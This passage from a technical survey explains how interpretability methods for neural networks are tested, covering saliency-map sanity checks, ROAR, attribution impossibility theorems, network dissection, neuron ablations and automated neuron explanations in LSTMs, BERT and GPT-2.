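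Even a pass-or-fail verdict requires a threshold. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if structural similarity (SSIM) falls below 0.99, so a slight change is enough. Some researchers designed methods with the test in mind. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that gradient times input still showed a bird whichever layer of a network was randomised, whereas a modified version stopped showing it at once. That result alone is weak evidence for the modification, because pure noise wouldn't show the bird either.

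In their second repair, Hedström and colleagues tried to avoid using a similarity measure by comparing how disordered a map's scores are before and after randomizing the whole network. They assumed that a random network should give a more disordered map. None of the ten methods they tested was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A seemingly more direct test is to hide the highlighted pixels and check whether the network still gets the answer right. But a photograph full of grey holes looks like nothing the network saw in training, so the network may fail because of the holes rather than the missing information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by training new networks on the damaged pictures, a procedure they called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain).

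The researchers used a saliency method to rank the pixels in every training and test picture, then replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. For each setting, they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch five times on the altered training pictures and measured its accuracy on the altered test pictures. If a ranking is good, replacing its top pixels should remove the most useful information first and make accuracy fall quickly. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, including ImageNet, with random rankings and an edge detector as controls.

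The random ranking shows why retraining matters. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures.

The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the picture, did worse than a single map despite needing many times the computation. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance across the noisy copies.

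A poor ROAR score doesn't prove that a map misdescribes the original network, because the score comes from a different, retrained network. Suppose the original recognises zebras by the stripes on the left flank, and a map correctly highlights them. Once the researcher removes those stripes, a new network can learn to use the right flank, and accuracy won't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that such redundancy can hide a drop until every copy of the information is gone. The removal can also reveal the class, since a map that traces the animal exactly leaves a zebra-shaped patch of grey that the new network can learn to recognise. ROAR is better at measuring which pixels in a dataset hold unduplicated information than at checking which ones a particular network used.

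### Planted cues

If researchers plant a spurious cue in the training data and confirm that the network relies on it, they know what a good saliency map should reveal. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) applied this idea in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by training a classifier on pictures whose backgrounds predicted the label. The saliency methods they tested revealed the classifier's reliance on the background, but could not reliably identify training pictures with wrong labels. Methods that alter the backward pass, such as guided backpropagation, also failed to distinguish a trained network from one with randomised upper layers. Human participants failed to identify defective networks from the maps and relied mostly on the predicted labels.

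A background is easy to see on a map, and the researchers knew to look for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what the cue is. They planted several kinds of cue and tested saliency maps, concept activation vectors and a method that ranks training examples by their influence. None of the three was effective, especially when the cue was something like a slight blur, which has no location for a map to highlight. Saliency maps also gave false alarms, suggesting that a network relied on a cue when it didn't.

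This undermines one of the main promises made for saliency maps. In the doctor-and-nurse case, Selvaraju and colleagues could recognise a highlighted face as a bad sign because they already understood how gender might matter. A map offers some confirmation to a developer who already suspects a visible cue, but the experiments give little reason to expect that it would lead a developer to suspect one.

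Researchers can also test methods without human judges by planting features. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) hid a few informative features among many random ones in artificial datasets. The informative features predicted the class only in combination, which makes them hard to find. Methods based on neural networks were far from reliable at identifying them, and some conventional feature-selection methods did better.

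### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. One team studying clinical trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this kind of inference is not guaranteed to be correct in general.

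Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

With a single feature, completeness alone can force the same score on two models that respond in opposite ways to an increase in the input. Suppose the output is 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so the score must be 1. One model with these values is a straight line, so raising the input further raises the output. Another climbs to 2 at the halfway point and then falls in a straight line back to 1, so raising the input further lowers the output. The plain gradient distinguishes them, since it is 1 for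 the first model and −2 for the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. Suppose a user looks at one feature's score and decides whether raising that feature would raise or lower the output. For any rule the user might follow, let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right among models of the first kind, and sensitivity its worst-case chance among models of the second kind. Then

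$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The same holds when the user asks whether the output depends on the feature at all near this input, as they would about a watermark on an X-ray.

The proof also requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, as a black image usually does. It needs a family of possible models rich enough to behave one way near the input and another further away, and ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. The theorem concerns the worst case over that family, so networks trained on real data may behave better.

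Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing almost everywhere. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was near chance. But the image test changed one pixel at a time, and people who look at saliency maps usually care about regions, so it is weaker evidence about the maps as people use them.

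The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is reliable for sufficiently small changes, or to linear models, where most methods recover the weights. It also doesn't address how to divide the difference from the baseline among the inputs, which is the question completeness was meant to answer. A user who needs to predict the effect of a change can also make it and rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and over 90% of real dependence detected. Their calculation assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

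*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can disagree about which of two features matters more, and the paper proves that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, when a bank retrains a loan model, the order of the reasons for its decisions may change even if the applicants have not.

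### Attention weights, the parallel case for text

Language model researchers had a similar dispute about attention. A model with attention gives each word in a sentence a weight, and the weights add up to one. These weights look like a saliency map, and many papers presented them as one. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on text classification and question answering with recurrent networks, which read one word after another. They found that the attention weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based scores. For many texts, they could also find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, so the original weights could hardly be the only explanation.

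Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights separately for each text with the rest of the model fixed, which doesn't show that a trained model would ever use such weights. On some of the datasets, a model with equal weights for all words did about as well, so learned attention added little there. They then trained whole models to use different weights while giving similar predictions. Those weights worked worse than the originals when built into a simpler model, which suggests that the originals did carry information about the task. Neither paper showed that attention weights are faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the evidence against them was weaker than Jain and Wallace's title implied, and that part of the disagreement was over whether an explanation must be the only one possible.

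### Which methods failed at what

| Purpose | Result |
|---|---|
| Showing what a network learned, on ordinary photographs | Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input failed when the user saw only absolute values. The plain gradient passed, with some help from noise. The result for Grad-CAM depended on the measure. |
| Finding the pixels whose removal costs a retrained network most | The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did. |
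| Confirming a visible cue that the user already suspects | The methods tested revealed a spurious background. |
| Discovering a cue that nobody suspects | Saliency maps were ineffective, as were concept activation vectors, and maps also raised false alarms. |
| Predicting the effect of changing an input | SHAP and integrated gradients have no general guarantee and did badly in experiments. The gradient works for very small changes. |
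| Dividing the output's difference from a baseline among the inputs | No test here counts against SHAP or integrated gradients for this purpose, but the answer depends on the baseline. |

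## What did network dissection measure, and why did labelling single neurons in image models lose ground?

Unlike a saliency map, which describes a picture, network dissection describes a unit. Bau and colleagues gave each unit a name, such as "crosswalk", and a score for how well the name fits.

### How a unit gets its label

Bau and colleagues got pictures with the concepts already marked by merging five existing collections into one, called Broden. Its labels cover colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and whole scenes. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

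They ran every Broden picture through the network and recorded each unit's activation at every position. For unit $k$ they set a threshold $T_k$ that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. Activation maps are much coarser than photographs, so they enlarged each map to the size of the picture and marked the area $M_k(x)$ where it reached the threshold. If $L_c(x)$ is the area that people marked as concept $c$ in picture $x$, the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

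$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator is the number of pixels in both areas, and the denominator is the number in at least one. The unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. To compare layers or networks, Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts among the labels. They called this the number of unique detectors, so ten units labelled "dog" count as one.

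Suppose a unit is active on 2,000 pixels and a concept covers 3,000, with 400 pixels in common. The score is 400/4,600, or 0.087, and the unit gets the label, although only 20% of its active area lies on the concept. The match is still far better than chance. If the 2,000 active pixels are the top 0.5% of 400,000, placing them at random would give an overlap of about 15 pixels and a score of about 0.003.

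The fixed threshold also limits the scores for very large concepts. If "sky" covered 80,000 of those 400,000 pixels, a unit could score at most 0.025 for it, even if every active pixel lay on sky. A low score can therefore result from a large concept rather than a poor detector. Bau and colleagues report that changing the 0.04 cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so comparisons between networks are safer than claims about a single unit.

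### What the labels showed about image networks

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed online workers the image patches that most activated each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They tested only units that people could already describe. In the last convolutional layer, these were 194 of the 256 units, and the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units detect.

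Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, broke the interpretable units down by type. In the first layer, people described 36 of the 57 as colour detectors and 2 as object detectors. In the fifth layer, they described 12 as colour detectors and 114 as object detectors. Among the architectures compared, ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

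A network's training task also affected the labels. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains several objects.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) counts the concepts matched by units in VGG-16, a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene using labels for scenes but not for objects. It used a slightly different procedure, with a 1% threshold and a second network instead of human annotators to mark the concepts. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 object classes but 25 parts.

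### The rotation test

Even a close match between a unit and a concept might not show that single units are special. Szegedy and others had reported in 2013 that random combinations of high-level units were as interpretable as the units themselves. If so, network dissection would find nameable concepts in almost any combination of units, and there would be no reason to focus on single ones.

Bau and colleagues tested whether nearly every direction is interpretable by rotating the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. They replaced its list of 256 activations $r$ with $Qr$, where $Q$ is a random rotation matrix. Each new activation mixes all the old ones, but the layer carries the same information. The next step can undo the rotation by multiplying by the transpose ($Q^TQr = r$), so the network's answers stay the same. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and partial rotations lowered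 it gradually. If nearly every direction were interpretable, the number should have stayed about the same.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn from the rotated activations. They froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

This result strongly supported studying single neurons. The experiment included a control that the method could have failed, as did the tests of saliency maps on random networks. Zhou and colleagues also found that some mixtures looked like good detectors of heads, for example, when judged by the pictures that activated them most, but scored worse over the whole dataset.

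The rotation test compares units only with random directions, so it doesn't show that units are the best directions to study. Units also don't match concepts equally well in every network. When Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, it had far fewer unique detectors than the version without it but about the same accuracy (50.5%, against 50.0%). They suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its activations as it learns.

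### Weak matches and shared concepts

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) objects that the evidence for single-unit concepts is weak. Even the best examples he found overlapped with their concept by only about 30%, and Bau and colleagues gave no reason for setting the cut-off as low as 0.04. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of the units passed this cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, though up to 37 units matched "airplane".

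A low overlap score does not necessarily mean that a unit's label is wrong. Even the network that marked concepts in the 2020 study, which was built for that task, had an average overlap of only 0.234 with the correct areas for objects. One VGG-16 unit scored 0.09 for "airplane", yet a simple threshold on its activation separated aircraft from other objects in ImageNet pictures with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A unit can thus respond reliably to airplanes without covering their outline. The 37 airplane units are a more serious problem for labelling single units, since they suggest that no single one of them holds the concept.

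Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested directly whether concepts are spread over several units. For each concept they learned a weight $w_k$ for every unit and predicted the concept's area from the weighted combination:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbf{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

$A_k$ is the unit's activation map, the bracket is 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Using only the best single unit is the special case in which every other weight is zero.

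On pictures held out from learning the weights, the weighted combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few examples or very small objects. In the fifth layer, performance peaked at about 16 units for objects and 128 for colours. Many units also served several concepts. About 15% of first-layer units were the best single match for at least 20 concepts each, while many units in other layers were the best match for none.

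Fong and Vedaldi also found many complete misses that the overall score did not show. For many pictures of a dog, the best single dog unit marked none of the animal, often because its activation never reached the threshold. Anyone who looks only at the pictures that activate a unit most will not see these cases.

These results are compatible with the rotation test. Single units match concepts better than random directions do, but directions fitted to a concept usually match better still. A researcher who wants to know where a network represents "dog" therefore has reason to look for a direction first and treat the single unit as a rough approximation.

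### Combining labels instead of units

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, still labelled single units but let each label combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their method starts with single concepts, adds one more at a time, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step. They applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes.

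Network dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The score rises to 0.17 with a formula of ten concepts that includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields. So the unit seems to detect sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the best single word on the list. Across the layer, the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some of that rise occurs because a search that may use more concepts can usually find a closer fit.

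Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had a meaningful combined label and the other 31% were polysemantic. One of the meaningful units, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no word. A single word was therefore often a poor description even of a unit with a coherent meaning.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that these formulas still describe only a unit's highest activations. They divide the activations into several ranges and search for a formula for each. The resulting description covers more of the unit's behaviour, but it is longer and loses the short, readable label that made network dissection attractive.

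### Switching units off

A label describes when a unit is active but not what the rest of the network does with its activation. Freiesleben argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing the unit damages the network's use of the concept.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed units from VGG-16 by forcing them to output zero. They identified the units whose removal most reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes. The top four were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing all four lowered accuracy on this task from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

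They then kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492. The network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy but could recognise almost nothing else. The pattern held on average across all the classes. Units with better-matching labels also tended to matter to more classes.

This is good evidence that the network uses a small part of the layer for each class, but weaker evidence that the labels are right, because Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units for their effect on accuracy rather than for their labels. They also measured only scene recognition, so the results don't show that a network without its "snow" unit can no longer recognise snow.

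Freiesleben is unconvinced by an earlier ablation study from the same group, which found an average loss of about 8% for a class. He also describes experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos discouraged units from responding selectively to particular classes during training, which sometimes improved performance. So a network may not need its nameable units to perform well.

### Editing generated pictures

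Image generators allow a more direct test, because a researcher can see whether the named object disappears. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, labelled the units of such generators by comparing their activations with the objects in the finished pictures. They then forced sets of units off to produce a picture $x_a$, or on to produce a picture $x_i$. The average causal effect of the units on concept $c$ is

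$$\delta_c = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $s_c$ marks the pixels that show the concept and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and positions. A large value means that the object tends to appear when the units are on and disappear when they are off.

In a network that generates images of conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 the researchers chose. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat them as essential to a conference room.

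In 2020, Bau and colleagues ran the most direct test of the labels, using a model that generates church scenes. They switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree". This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The units had the effect their label implied, though nearly half the tree area remained. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky, so a unit's effect also depends on the surrounding scene.

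Bau and colleagues also used the method to repair an image generator. They spent about ten minutes finding 20 units that were active in pictures with visible flaws. Switching off those units reduced the pictures' distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. They measured this on pictures that strongly activated the faulty units, so the improvement in ordinary pictures may be smaller.

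These experiments answer part of Freiesleben's objection, and he calls *GAN Dissection* a strong step in the right direction. But they were done on image generators, whose units activate before the picture is produced. In a classifier, a unit can respond to trees without later layers using its activation to recognise them.

### Do pictures help people predict a unit's behaviour?

Feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to without relying on a list of concepts. Starting from noise, a program changes the pixels in small steps, following the gradient of the unit's activation, until it reaches a picture that activates the unit strongly. Left alone, this usually produces a noisy pattern, so researchers add rules that favour smoother or more natural pictures:

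$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a_k(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

Here $a_k$ is the unit's activation, $R$ is a penalty for unnatural pictures and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The result depends on the penalty as well as the unit, and can also change with the starting noise. Freiesleben shows three visualisations of one unit that appear to contain cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthetic feature visualizations help people predict what activates a channel in the image classifier Inception V1. Each participant saw reference pictures for one channel, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference pictures and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs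 that activated the channel, which were included only as a baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Without any reference pictures, they did little better than guessing.

Experts did no better than other participants, and units that earlier researchers had picked as especially clear gave no significant advantage. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations, which made the task as easy as possible. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people can predict moderate activations. It may also have favoured the ordinary photographs, because the test pictures were photographs.

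A second experiment tested the claim that synthetic pictures isolate what causes a unit to respond. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), participants chose which of two altered versions of a picture activated the unit more. They did better than chance with every kind of reference picture. Synthetic pictures gave them a substantial advantage over having no reference, but not over alternatives such as ordinary photographs. A researcher who wants to understand a unit can therefore usually learn at least as much from real photographs that activate it.

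### Free-text labels and current use

The need for hand-marked pictures also limited network dissection. In a network that generates pictures of living rooms, one unit responded to the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, but it got no confident label because the list of concepts did not include that shape. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating written labels for units, notes that network dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas need pictures with marked areas and apply mainly to convolutional networks.

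From 2022, researchers developed ways to label units in image models without such a fixed set of annotations. MILAN writes a phrase describing the image regions that most activate a unit. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to find the word that best fits a unit's activations. MAIA, from 2024, uses a language model that can read images to propose an explanation and run experiments to test it. Other researchers have applied automated labelling to neurons in language models.

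Free-text labels remove the limit on vocabulary, but not the difficulty that Fong and Vedaldi found. If a concept is spread over 16 units, a better label for each unit still doesn't show how the network represents the concept. This gave researchers a reason to study directions in activation space instead, even in image models, where single units had looked most promising.

Researchers have continued to use network dissection for comparison. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), for example, compares its concept directions with those from network dissection and Net2Vec.

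Researchers were also still improving the label formulas in late 2025. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the human annotations with areas that a model marks, and lets the user add or remove concepts. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses the risk that Mu and Andreas's step-by-step search misses the best formula. Checking every formula in their setting would take about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations. Both papers still match a unit's active area with marked concepts, so this part of network dissection continues under the same name in a small line of research on image models.

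## What have single neurons in language models been found to encode?

Researchers had no ready text equivalent of network dissection's annotated pictures, so the first to study single neurons in language models guessed what each neuron encoded by watching its activity as the model read.

### Memory cells in recurrent networks

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry a memory forward. In the most common design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), the memory consists of cells. Each cell holds one number $c_t$, which changes at every step $t$:

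$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

The network computes a proposed new value $g_t$ and three gates between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new value is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell's value reaches the rest of the network. While $f_t$ stays near 1 and $i_t$ stays near 0, the cell keeps its value, so a single cell can store one fact about a text.

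Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They coloured each character by the value of one cell. One cell started high at the beginning of a line and fell slowly until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell kept its value for about 230 characters, although training couldn't directly link characters more than 100 apart. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the network first learns such cells from short quotations, and that they then also work on long ones.

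They didn't switch any of these cells off, so the colours show what the cells correlate with, but not what the network uses them for. Lines in *War and Peace* end about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted those endings better than a model given only the last 20 characters. Something in the network must therefore track the position in the line. This is some indirect evidence that the network uses the cell in the picture for that, but it could be using something else.

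### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a 4,096-unit variant of the LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews. It learned only to predict the next byte, usually one character in English text. They then fitted a simple classifier to the model's memory at the end of a review, with a penalty that favours few units, and noticed that one unit tracked whether the review was positive or negative.

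On IMDB film reviews, a cut-off on this unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues conclude that the model stores almost all its information about sentiment in this one unit. That goes slightly too far, because the other 4,095 units could hold a second copy of the same information, even though they add little to what this unit provides. Testing this would require measuring how well the other units classify reviews without it.

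Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. At 1 the model produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it produced mostly complaints, though some of those reviews also contained positive sentences. So the unit influences the output, which Karpathy and colleagues hadn't shown for their cells. However, Radford and colleagues gave only sample texts and didn't count how often the change worked. The model was also trained only on product reviews, where knowing the reviewer's opinion helps to predict many words, so it isn't surprising that it tracks sentiment closely. The result is weak evidence about how many concepts would get their own unit in a model trained on all kinds of text.

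### Two units for singular and plural

The most thorough of these early studies, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), examined grammar in an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. After "the boys near the car", the network should give "greet" a higher probability than "greets". A network that matches the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "car", will get this wrong.

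When each of the 1,300 units was set to zero in turn, only two consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

| Example | Whole network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | drop under 10 points | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | drop under 10 points |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | drop under 10 points |
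| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | drop under 10 points | drop under 10 points |

Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. When the network reads a singular subject, the input gate of unit 988 opens and the cell stores a value. While the network processes "near the cars", the input gate stays almost closed and the forget gate stays near 1, so "cars" can't overwrite that value. Just before the verb, the output gate opens, and the weights from the unit to the output layer favour singular verb forms.

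Lakretz and colleagues found another unit, 1150, that tracks whether the current word is inside a phrase separating the subject from its verb. It has strong connections to the two number units, which suggests that the network uses some sentence structure to control how long it stores the subject's grammatical number.

In short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing any single unit made little difference, because the rest of the network briefly holds a copy of the subject's number, which is enough when the verb follows closely. A linear classifier trained on the network's cells without units 776 and 988 could still predict the subject's number shortly after the subject. After a second noun, it predicted that noun's number instead.

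This is good evidence because the ablations, the gates and the output weights all point to the same two units, and the main findings held in networks trained from other random starting points. The ablation results also depend heavily on the test sentences. On a set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect, so a researcher with only that set would have missed the singular unit.

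LSTMs may be unusually likely to contain single units with clear functions, because each cell has its own gates and can preserve its value across time steps. Transformers have no such cells and compute each MLP neuron's activation afresh at every token.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and others, 2021) showed that this can be misleading in BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. The same neuron could appear to encode a single simple concept when the sentences came from one dataset and a different concept when they came from another.

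Polysemantic neurons can cause this, but Bolukbasi and others identified a more general reason. A dataset contains only a narrow slice of possible sentences, and BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together in its activation space. The sentences that score highest in almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, so a reader will find a theme even if the neuron encodes something much more complicated. They saw the same effect with weighted combinations of neurons, so replacing neurons with directions doesn't remove it. They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets.

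### Knowledge neurons

Dai and others (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that encode particular facts. They gave BERT sentences with a word blanked out, such as the name of a country's capital. They then scored each MLP neuron with integrated gradients, using the neuron's activation in place of a pixel, zero as the baseline and the probability of the correct answer as the output.

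A neuron can score highly because of the fact or because of some word in the sentence. To separate the two, Dai and others phrased each fact in several ways and kept only the neurons that scored highly across many of the phrasings. This usually left a handful of "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by roughly 30% on average, and doubling them raised it by about as much.

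A 30% fall is a real effect for so few neurons, but it may not change the model's answer. If the probability of "Dublin" falls from 0.60 to 0.42, it may well still answer "Dublin".

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu and others (2024) challenged the term "knowledge neuron". They applied the same procedure to grammar and found neurons for rules such as whether a noun goes with "this" or "these". The procedure therefore finds neurons that make a particular word more likely, whether because of a fact about the world or a rule of English. They concluded that the idea that MLP neurons store facts is at best an oversimplification, and that the patterns in those weights don't amount to knowledge.

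Their result undermines the inference from "these neurons raise the probability of 'Dublin'" to "the fact is stored here", though it doesn't contradict the neurons' measured effect on BERT's answers. Someone who wants to store or erase a fact needs the second claim to be true, because a neuron that only promotes a word will also affect sentences unrelated to the fact.

### Letting one model explain another

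Inspecting neurons by hand is slow, and GPT-2 XL has about 300,000 of them in its MLP layers. Bills and others at OpenAI (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work with GPT-4, a much larger model. Their procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages on which the neuron was strongly active, with the activation marked for each token, and writes a short description.
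2. In a separate run, GPT-4 gets only the description and some other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
3. The correlation between the predicted and the actual activations is the explanation's score. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

Cunningham and colleagues later used this kind of score for the directions of their sparse autoencoders. A vague or wrong description should lead to bad predictions, so nobody has to judge whether the description sounds convincing. But the score is a correlation, so strong activations affect it most. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the predicted activations are 0, 0, 10 and 0. The score is 0.97, even though the prediction missed one of the two tokens that activated the neuron.

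GPT-4's explanations scored at least 0.8 for about 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 0.6% of the total. Bills and others say an explanation with such a score accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour when it is highly active. OpenAI acknowledged on publication that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. GPT-4 therefore found no good short description for most of the neurons.

### Testing the best explanations

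Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 explanations chosen at random from the 1,700 best. They took each explanation as a prediction that the neuron activates on the words the explanation covers and on no others. To test whether the neuron activates on the covered words, they had a language model list about 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences, which they also checked by hand. To test whether it activates on other words, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them.

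On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the words its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the words that activated the neuron. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday in one sentence but not to Thursday in another. A neuron for colour words missed magenta. The explanations were still far better than chance, since they predicted almost nothing when paired with random neurons.

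An explanation with so many errors can score above 0.8, according to Huang and colleagues, because of the texts used to score it. These were ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000", for example, an explanation might wrongly add "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost never lower the score. In Huang and colleagues' test, half the words would be "2001". Among their 300 neurons, higher original scores didn't go with better results on their test (the correlation was −0.1), though all of those scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation to appear.

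They also combined neurons with similar explanations in a linear classifier. A classifier using 16 of these neurons scored 0.73 at detecting the concept, where 1 means no errors, compared with 0.69 for one using 16 random neurons from the same layer. When a classifier can weight several neurons, choosing them by their explanations helps very little.

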